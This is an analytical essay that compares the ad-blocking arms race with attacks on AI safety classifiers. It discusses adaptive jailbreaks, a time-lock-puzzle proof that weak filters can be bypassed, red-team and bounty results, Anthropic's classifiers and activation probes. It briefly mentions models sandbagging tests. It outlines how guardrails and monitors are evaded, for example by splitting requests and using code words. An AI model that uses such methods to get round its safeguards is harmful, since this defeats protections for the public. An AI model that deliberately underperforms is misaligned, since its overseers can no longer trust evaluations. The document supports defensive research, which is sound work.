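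Once filter-list maintainers learn to recognise an evasion service, they can block it on every site that uses it. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) found PageFair on 67 of the 5,000 most popular sites, and one filter list, Nano Defender, caught it on all of them. PageFair also sold statistics on ad blocking, so some of the 67 sites may never have tried to show ads to people with blockers.

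### Three small contests in place of an endless one

Costs can explain why most publishers don't try to evade filters. Storey and colleagues examine what happens when publishers do. They argue that only a few kinds of move are available and that users have the advantage in the long run, whereas many people expected each side to keep answering the other's latest move forever.

Their model treats the user, the browser and the ad blocker as one side, and the publisher and its advertisers as the other. At any moment the two sides are in one of four states:

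1. The user sees ads.
2. The blocker removes them.
3. The publisher detects the blocker, and can ask the user to switch it off or withhold the article.
4. The blocker removes both the ads and the code that detects it.

The publisher is ahead in states 1 and 3, and the user is ahead in states 2 and 4. Three pairs of moves connect the states.

| States | Publisher's move | User's move |
|---|---|---|
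| 1 and 2 | disguise the ads | install or improve a blocker |
| 2 and 3 | test for a blocker | hide the blocker from the test |
| 3 and 4 | disguise the code that tests for a blocker | find that code and disable it |

The model separates problems that filter lists had treated as one. Sites can get around ad blocking by disguising ads or by detecting the blocker, but a rule that recognises disguised ads doesn't hide the blocker.

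The central argument is that a browser extension has more privilege, or control over other programs, than the scripts on a page. The extension can intercept the functions those scripts use to inspect the page, change the results, and alter the scripts themselves, while the scripts have no such power over the extension. Once a blocker starts disabling detection code, the publisher can disguise that code better but cannot disable the blocker in return, so the arms race has no further stage.

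To test the idea, Storey and colleagues borrowed a technique from rootkits, malicious programs that hide by falsifying what the operating system reports. Their prototype covers each ad with a blank box and modifies 40 browser functions so that the page's scripts can't find the boxes. They tried it on 50 sites that tested for ad blockers. It hid the ads on all 50, and none detected it. A second prototype, which used text patterns to find and disable the detection code, also worked on all 50 sites.

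Those sites had designed their tests to catch ordinary blockers, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the prototypes would work against publishers who had studied them. To keep the blocker hidden, the browser also has to download the ads, because a missing request would reveal the blocker to the server. The user therefore saves no data and gets no protection from tracking. The model doesn't cover tracking, though much of the measured evasion consists of tracking scripts.

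Privilege matters less in the contest between states 1 and 2, since a blocker with full control of the page still has to recognise an ad. Here the researchers rely on American and European legal rules that require advertisers to make ads recognisable to people. A blocker that judges a page by its appearance, an approach they call perceptual ad blocking, should therefore always have a visible sign to detect.

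All of this assumes that users control their browsers. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that a browser maker funded by advertising might not cooperate, and expected others to step in. Chrome has since restricted what extensions can do, but *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) found that four blockers blocked ads just as well under the new rules. Gamba and colleagues note that Firefox and Brave still allow full filtering.

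Even where the assumption holds, the model limits which kinds of moves the two sides make, but not how often they repeat them. Adblock Plus' rules for stopping circumvention scripts are close to the fourth state. Neither side turned to a new kind of move, as the model predicts, but the few people maintaining the list were still in an arms race because they had to keep rewriting the rules.

### How the work grows

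Storey and colleagues also compare how much work each kind of blocker needs as the web grows. They consider only what the work is proportional to and ignore how hard each unit of work is.

The work of maintaining a filter list grows with the number of sites plus the number of third-party advertising scripts. Element-hiding rules target individual sites and network rules target individual ad suppliers, so if the numbers of sites and suppliers both double, the list needs about twice as many rules. In 2015, EasyList's editors made about 8,000 edits, adding about 21,600 rules and removing about 10,000.

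Other designs avoid this problem. The work of hiding a blocker grows with the number of browser functions that could reveal it, not with the number of websites. Perceptual blocking needs a new module for each standard way of labelling ads, and there are few of those. The researchers also sketch two designs whose workload would stay constant as the web grew. One runs a hidden second copy of each page for the publisher's scripts to inspect. The other compares how a page's code behaves with and without a blocker to find and disable the detection code. They built neither, and say the first would take a massive engineering effort.

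Some blocker designs depend on having only a few variants to recognize, and publishers can sometimes add more. The blocker that disables detection code needs a pattern for each version of that code. In 2016, researchers found that many sites shared a small number of versions. A year later, Storey and colleagues counted 40 versions on their 50 sites, and suspected that publishers were writing their own so that existing patterns wouldn't match. Publishers could also invent new labels for ads, though these would still have to satisfy regulators.

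The comparison is probably unfair to filter lists. It rests on the assumption that every site and every supplier needs its own rule, but the 2010 rule for `.com/ads/` covers any site that uses the ordinary folder name, including sites newer than the rule. EasyList's slow growth between 2019 and 2024 also suggests that the number of rules need not grow as fast as the web. The work grows in proportion to the number of sites only when sites start to hide their ads in different ways.

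### Facebook and the limits of averages

Averages don't show the scale of Facebook's effort to get around ad blockers. On 9 August 2016, the company announced that it would show ads to desktop users who ran ad blockers. It changed its pages so that the box around an ad looked the same in the code as the box around a friend's post. The remaining differences were in the contents of the boxes, but element-hiding rules at the time could select a box only by its own attributes or by the boxes around it. Adblock Plus found a flaw in the disguise within days, and Facebook fixed it. Adblock Plus still could not block ads in the news feed when Storey and colleagues published their paper in 2017.

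Facebook's desktop advertising revenue grew by 22%, or about $1 billion a year, even as people used the desktop site less. The researchers attribute part of that growth to Facebook's evasion of ad blockers.

Facebook faced few of the obstacles that discourage other publishers from evading filters. It serves its own ads from its own site, so it had no customers whose pages still used old addresses, and maintainers could not punish it by blocking outside scripts. It could also afford engineers to respond to every new rule. The 2018 crawl would have missed Facebook's evasion because it ignored element-hiding rules and its browser never logged in to see a news feed. Even if the crawl had detected the evasion, Facebook would have counted as one site in 10,000, although people spent more time there than on any other website.

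## The case that AI safety classifiers will be defeated

A filter list that fails on Facebook can still be useful because it works on thousands of other sites. Security researchers judge a defence more harshly, by how well it withstands the strongest attacker who targets it. Pessimists say AI safety classifiers fail by that standard, citing the history of similar contests, a mathematical proof and a long series of successful attacks.

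### Attackers move second

Once a developer releases a defence, attackers can study it for as long as they like. When they get past it, the developer usually fixes only the flaw they used. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) called this a cat-and-mouse game in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a paper about refusal training. They argued that developers patch each jailbreak with "bandaids" while many similar attacks may still work.

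Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until somebody found a more principled way to defend a model. Their argument rests mostly on a lesson from computer security, that defenders cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far less effort than new defences. Bloggers can find jailbreaks and keep lists of the ones that work, while a new defence takes research and retraining and often fails against other kinds of attack.

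The problem has been compared to memory errors in older programming languages such as C. A computer keeps a program's instructions and its user's data in the same memory, and an attacker who finds a bug can often make the computer treat data as instructions. Decades of patching have not ended these attacks, but newer languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors behind them. A language model has a similar weakness because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. For 22 months, one well-known phrase was enough to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. On this view, defenders can win, but probably not by patching.

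A classifier that only labels text is less likely to confuse data with instructions, so the memory comparison applies less to it than to the model. The cost argument applies to both.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that principled defences are within reach. Earlier research on fooling AI systems dealt mainly with image classifiers and limited the attacker to small changes, such as altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Under such limits, researchers could sometimes prove that no permitted change would fool the classifier, but even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved. Someone attacking a language model can send any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so it is unclear what a proof of safety would need to show. Rando and colleagues count external classifiers among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can quantify,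 and warn that the field may spend another decade without meaningful progress.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that adaptation works. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with collections of old attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

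Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 defences they tested over 90% of the time by fitting their attacks to each defence. They used programs that try a prompt, measure how close it came to working and then vary it, and they ran a competition with more than 500 people. Two of the defences add markers or repeat the user's request to keep the model on its task. A benchmark's stock attacks had beaten these as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The competitors succeeded in every scenario.

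Like those near-zero figures, EasyPrivacy's success against sites that kept Google Analytics' default settings is weak evidence of how well a filter works against opponents who try to beat it, because those sites weren't trying.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to the model's parameters, which users of a hosted model don't have. They did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Co-author Sander Schulhoff drew a blunter conclusion in an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*: "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." A patch removes a bug from ordinary software, whereas training a model against one attack may only make that attack less likely to work.

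### A filter with less computing power than the model

A group of cryptographers went further and proved that a filter much weaker than the model behind it cannot be relied on to protect every model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, published the first version of the proof, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised one. The main theorem concerns filters that read prompts before the model does. It rests on these assumptions:

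- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter cannot see the model's parameters, although its makers may send the model as many test prompts as they like beforehand.
- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through, and there are a great many different ordinary prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve, however many computers work on it at once. The best-known design, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver starts with *r* and squares *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The setter can skip most of the work because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can calculate (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and the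 powers of *r* repeat with a period that divides that number.

With *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, for example, *n* is 77 and the powers of 2 repeat at least every 60 steps. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. The setter divides 1,024 by 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2 to the power 4, or 16. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings to reach 16. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor a large enough *n*. The setter can choose *t* to make the puzzle take as long as desired.

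In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter is allowed to run. The attacker prepares the puzzle so that it looks like random digits to anyone without time to solve it. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random digits to choose among possible next words. If it uses the puzzle instead, the prompt still looks ordinary. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

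A fast filter that could tell these prompts from ordinary ones could also tell the puzzle from random digits without solving it, which the fourth assumption rules out. Any fast filter must therefore let both kinds of prompt through at almost the same rate, so one that lets nearly all ordinary prompts through also lets nearly all the disguised ones through. More training data would not help, because the filter would still not have time to solve the puzzle.

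The theorem proves only that such a model exists. The cryptographers built theirs to look for hidden puzzles, and in 2025 they conceded that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argued that weaknesses that look artificial in theory tend to turn up in practice, citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, once regarded as a theoretical edge case, that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. In 2026 they added that an outside body may have to filter models it cannot inspect. Its filter would need to work on any model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it can't.

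That reply is convincing for a regulator who wants one filter for everyone's models, but weaker for a company guarding a single model it built. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* presents the result as covering any filter-based system, which is more than the theorem proves.

Most hosted systems also check the model's answer, and Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about these output filters. It covers filters that run for longer than the model itself, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop clients with certain characteristics. The harm may not be visible until someone carries out the plan. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Working malware or a weapon recipe probably falls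 in between, since an expert could often identify it on sight but might miss a disguised version.

They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, and that developers have to use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability. In the 2025 version, they write that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment".

### Guardrails that stay the same

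In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly argues that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails, which here include training and data cleaning as well as classifiers. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, with guardrails in the place of the rules.

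NIST's announcement described the result more narrowly, as a proof that a *fixed* set of guardrails is not universally robust against prompts that adapt to it. This is nearly a formal version of the argument that attackers move second. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find such a prompt, or whether the developer could block it before the attacker got much use out of it.

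Vassilev's own advice assumes that defenders will keep working. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev wants testers to look for new attacks constantly and developers to update the guardrails after each one, much as EasyList's maintainers do for ad blocking. Vassilev also wants organisations to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

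### Testers keep getting through

The evidence includes tests of real systems as well as proofs about contrived models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading AI companies. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested. These jailbreaks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

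The Institute's experts found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, though they had expected more capable models to resist better. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The experts warn that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the monitor too, because the model may be able to interpret exchanges that the monitor can't. This gap between model and monitor is a practical version of the one in the cryptographers' theorem.

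Attacks have continued to succeed in 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only days, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards on requests about chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026.

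An attacker can keep trying, so even a 1.4% success rate adds up. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 50 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. At 5.7%, it would take only about 12. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests probably fail every time while others get through easily, and a company may close the account long before the fiftieth try. A single success also gives the attacker only one answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak would.

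One set of tests seems to contradict the claim that every system is defeated. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran it against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

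Pessimists can fairly reply that FAR.AI's toolkit simulated a low-effort attacker and that its researchers held some attacks back, so the test was closer to the stock tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised than to an attack by a determined opponent. FAR.AI calls the ranking a floor and expects that skilled people would find more attacks that work. The Institute did use skilled people, but its finding covers systems released up to October 2025, and a universal jailbreak for those doesn't prove that there is one for every later system.

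### What a bypass costs

FAR.AI's results are more useful for estimating how much an attacker has to spend. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000 for each of the two strongest models. Jailbreaking each of the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300. An attack that worked on Grok in every field tested cost $58.

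The main weakness in the pessimists' case is that it doesn't show whether a bypass costs $58 or millions. The theorems establish only that a bypass exists, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the expense of finding one. Filter lists have had well-known holes for twenty years, yet most publishers in the 2018 crawl don't seem to have used them. The Institute also reports that its experts now take much longer to break the best-defended systems.

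Even if the first bypass is hard to find, later attackers may not face the same difficulty, because a jailbreak is only text and whoever finds it can share it. FAR.AI's researchers built some of their successful attacks from pieces that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Automated attacks may also make bypasses easier to find. The difficulty of finding a bypass therefore protects a system only while the developer can find and close bypasses before they spread, and some bypasses would do far more damage than others in the meantime.

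### Giving the filter more computing power

Developers could also avoid the main theorem by breaking its first assumption and letting the filter run for as long as the model, which would give it time to solve the puzzle. This would be expensive, because the extra computation adds cost and delay to every request. That is partly why Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filter model that developers can add to their own systems, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might guard. Developers couldn't avoid the expense by saving the extra computation for suspicious prompts, because the disguised prompts in the theorem don't look suspicious.

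Ball and colleagues also objected in 2025 that a filter as powerful as the model could be used in its place, and that someone would have to check that the filter itself was safe. The objection is strong when nobody trusts the model, which is the situation they had in mind. But a company that mostly trusts its own model and worries about what its users will do could reasonably run a second copy as a filter, if it were willing to pay for it.

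A filter could use less compute by drawing on work the model has already done. As a model processes a prompt, it produces large sets of numbers, called internal representations, that a detector can read. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) argues for detecting jailbreaks from these representations instead of relying only on prompts and answers. The model in the theorem has to unlock the hidden request before it can obey, so a detector might catch the request at that point without solving the puzzle again. The theorem doesn't cover such a detector, because it assumes a filter that can't see the model's internals.

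Detectors that the theorem doesn't cover aren't necessarily secure, because attackers can adapt to them too. The Institute's closest evidence is about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. On small models, detectors that used internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors given only the text got worse as the tasks became harder. Both kinds became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, even though no one was trying to fool them.

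## The case that AI safety classifiers can hold

Optimists about AI safety classifiers argue that a classifier succeeds if getting past it takes so much skill and time that few people manage it. They also argue that developers can now achieve this without refusing many ordinary requests or spending much on computing. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from outside experts who timed how long they took to break such defences.

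### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which was designed to stop only universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on one question in ten is of little use to that person. The attacker therefore has to beat the filter repeatedly, whereas a publisher earns money from every ad that gets past a blocker.

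Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks.
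4. The team trains classifiers, which are themselves language models, to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. It adds harmless requests written by contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.

Staff can cover a new danger by adding a category to the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier gave a new score estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

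### Two tests of about 3,000 hours

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

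The researchers traced one apparently successful report to a software fault. The classifier had flagged the answer correctly, but the system kept sending text for up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that worked from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, but the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to distinguish that rise from chance.

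In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because they could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

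Nobody broke the prototype, which refused too many requests to be released, but somebody broke the public system after a similar amount of effort. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But the results are also what one would expect if some of the prototype's strength came from Anthropic giving it a wide safety margin.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

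Later attacks exploited the split between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in terms that look innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

These disguises also make the model less useful. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Defenders shouldn't rely on this loss, though, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's tests, cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

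Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks it again alongside the answer as the model writes. A code word that looks innocent in the answer is easier to recognise next to the prompt that defined it. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now processed every answer.

To reduce computation, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. It reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10%, to the larger classifier. Because a flag from the first classifier leads only to a second check, not a refusal, the researchers could make it very sensitive without annoying users. Snyder and colleagues' two-stage ad blocker saved work in a similar way.

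The lightweight classifier still had to process every exchange, and it accounted for 77% of the remaining compute. The last step was to replace it with something that uses almost no compute.

### A probe on the model's internal activity

A linear probe is a simple detector of the kind that Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't cover, because it reads the model's internal representations, also called activations. It multiplies each number in them by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

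*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The only extra work is the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues count the operations for an open model with 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

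The researchers had to train a simple probe out of two kinds of mistake. A single odd word can sharply raise its score, so they average the score over 16 tokens. The probe also learns from labels that cover the whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalize it for scoring those sentences as harmless. The researchers weight each position by *e* to the power of its score, so a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe then gets almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

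On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as the larger separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

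### What the new design achieved

Anthropic tested each stage of the design by paying people to attack it. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
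| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. The first system added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, while the last adds less than 1%, so a company can now afford a filter that reads everything.

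The refusal rates are good, but the improvement is easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper. But when they rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one.

The gain in security is harder to judge because serious bypasses were so rare. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious bypass, which took its finder 30 hours. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed half the questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 between the earlier and later tests, and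 the systems guarded different models.

No attempt on the final system produced a universal jailbreak, whereas testers found four for the first system, after an average of 27 hours each. Paid testers also found none for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers could do.

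### Ordinary filters against published jailbreaks

Few developers have Anthropic's classifiers, and many use filters that anyone can download or rent. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that researchers usually test jailbreaks on a model with no filter on the prompt or the answer. They ran ten published attack methods against seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. Nearly every method was detectable by at least one filter, so they concluded that earlier studies had probably overestimated how well the attacks work in practice.

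However, detection by "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet, because a filter that blocks everything will detect any attack. One of the six, PromptGuard, flagged every harmful request in a separate test without jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless one.

The best evidence for Xin and colleagues' conclusion comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they used as a filter. It let through at most 9% of jailbreak attempts with any method on any model. Without jailbreaks, it caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 14% of harmless ones, so 88% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, was more balanced. It caught 96% of harmful requests and flagged 6% of harmless ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. But in the worst case, it let through 48% of jailbreak attempts.

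Both false-positive rates are probably far higher than a company could tolerate in a general-purpose assistant, even on difficult requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with o3's error rates would raise about 141 flags for every 1,000 requests, and 140 of them would be wrong. Ordinary users would see fewer false flags than that, because the researchers deliberately chose harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. The o3 filter also cost about a cent per exchange.

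Xin and colleagues then let an attacker adapt. They took an automated method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, and ran it against a small model behind OpenAI's moderation filter. Without the filter, the method succeeded 97.6% of the time. With the filter, it succeeded 28.4% of the time if it didn't take the filter into account, and 88.3% if it kept rewriting until its output also passed the filter. The extra rewriting raised the average number of rounds from about two to about three and a half.

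They read this as a sign that filters make jailbreaks meaningfully harder. The numbers seem to support the pessimists more, since the filter lost most of its effectiveness when an attacker tried for another round or two. But OpenAI's filter was one of the weaker ones, catching only 77% of undisguised harmful requests, and the attacker could check every attempt against it without being banned. The experiment shows how little protection a developer gets by adding a general-purpose filter and leaving it unchanged. By contrast, Anthropic's bounty hunters needed many hours for each success.

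### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to compare companies because its experts have attacked most of the leading systems. They timed how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart, which the Institute doesn't name. The first took 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to invent a new attack.

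The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also argues that delay is useful even if attackers eventually break every defence. Other developers will sooner or later build equally capable models more cheaply, some of them without safeguards, but strong defences on the leading systems give governments and others time to prepare before dangerous abilities become easy to get.

Seven hours of an expert's time is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group, and the figure comes from a comparison of only two systems. Xander Davies, who leads the team that carries out these attacks, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The first system might also have taken hours to break if nobody had published an attack that worked on it.

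Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that attackers automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the Institute's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Better tools of this kind could reduce the expert hours needed even if the model's defences stayed the same.

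According to Davies, the progress came mainly from companies' targeted investment, including separate classifiers and extra training. This is encouraging because a company can buy better protection, but it also means that protection is strong only where somebody has paid for it. On one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between the two systems. Across recent models from different companies, the time needed to find a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

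### Measurements from 2026

Newer results suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology, at least at some companies. The Star reports that in spring 2026 Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Hacking advice may already have been harder to get than the "other harms" in the earlier test, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But six hours is close to what the best-defended system had required for biology.

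FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Claude Fable 5, whose classifier Anthropic had already repaired after an early bypass. They also found none for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that an experienced attacker assembled by hand. Against weaker models, the attacker's expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks from 63 to 385 for Grok 4.5 and from 18 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is encouraging that it produced none against the stronger ones. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, and name Anthropic's classifiers as an example.

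However, they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which seem to matter most against a good defence. GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet the Institute found a universal jailbreak for it within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. GPT-5.6 Sol came with additional detection systems, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that gets that model to help with cyberattacks too.

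These results are compatible if strong classifiers stop people who recombine known tricks but only slow down people who can invent new ones. That would still be a considerable achievement, since the first group is presumably much larger. It would also make the best AI classifiers harder to get past than filter lists, which a publisher can usually evade by changing an address.

### Strength in one field

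Anthropic tested its classifiers mainly on weapons of mass destruction, which may be the easiest serious danger to filter. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to scale up production of a restricted chemical, so a classifier can block the whole subject and few people will notice. The Institute also says that any kind of misuse is easier to defend against when the category has fewer harmless uses. A 0.05% refusal rate for this kind of classifier therefore gives little idea of how many programmers an equally effective malware classifier would block.

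Developers can also improve safeguards in one field and neglect the others. Timm and colleagues' expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Davies, whose team has watched these defences improve for two years, thinks the field is still "a long way from cracking it". Whenever defenders made progress, the Institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and Davies expects them to keep doing so. If so, the time needed for a bypass will keep rising only at companies that keep investing in defences, and only for the kinds of misuse they choose to defend against.

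## Does judging content by its meaning stop cheap evasion?

Evading a filter list is easy partly because a publisher can change an ad's address or folder without changing the ad. If a filter recognised the ad itself, the publisher would have to alter the ad to get past it, and many alterations would make the ad worse. Researchers have built several filters that try to recognise ads this way, and their results are relevant to AI classifiers, which also judge content directly.

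### Recognising ads as a person would

Perceptual ad blocking, which Storey and colleagues proposed, relies on laws that require ads to be recognisable to people. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces such a rule, and two EU directives contain similar ones. Much of the industry also follows AdChoices, a self-regulation scheme that puts a small icon in the corner of an ad. To remove the signs that identify an ad, a publisher would have to break the rules or persuade the industry to adopt a new label.

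When Storey and colleagues announced their blocker, they said it was meant to find ads "the same way a human would". On Facebook, it finds boxes as wide as a news-feed post or a sidebar item, then searches them for the word "Sponsored" and a link to Facebook's page about its ads. On other sites, it looks for the AdChoices icon, allowing for small variations, and can read labels that are images of text. The Facebook part took 63 lines of code and the AdChoices part 28, on top of a shared library of about 650 lines.

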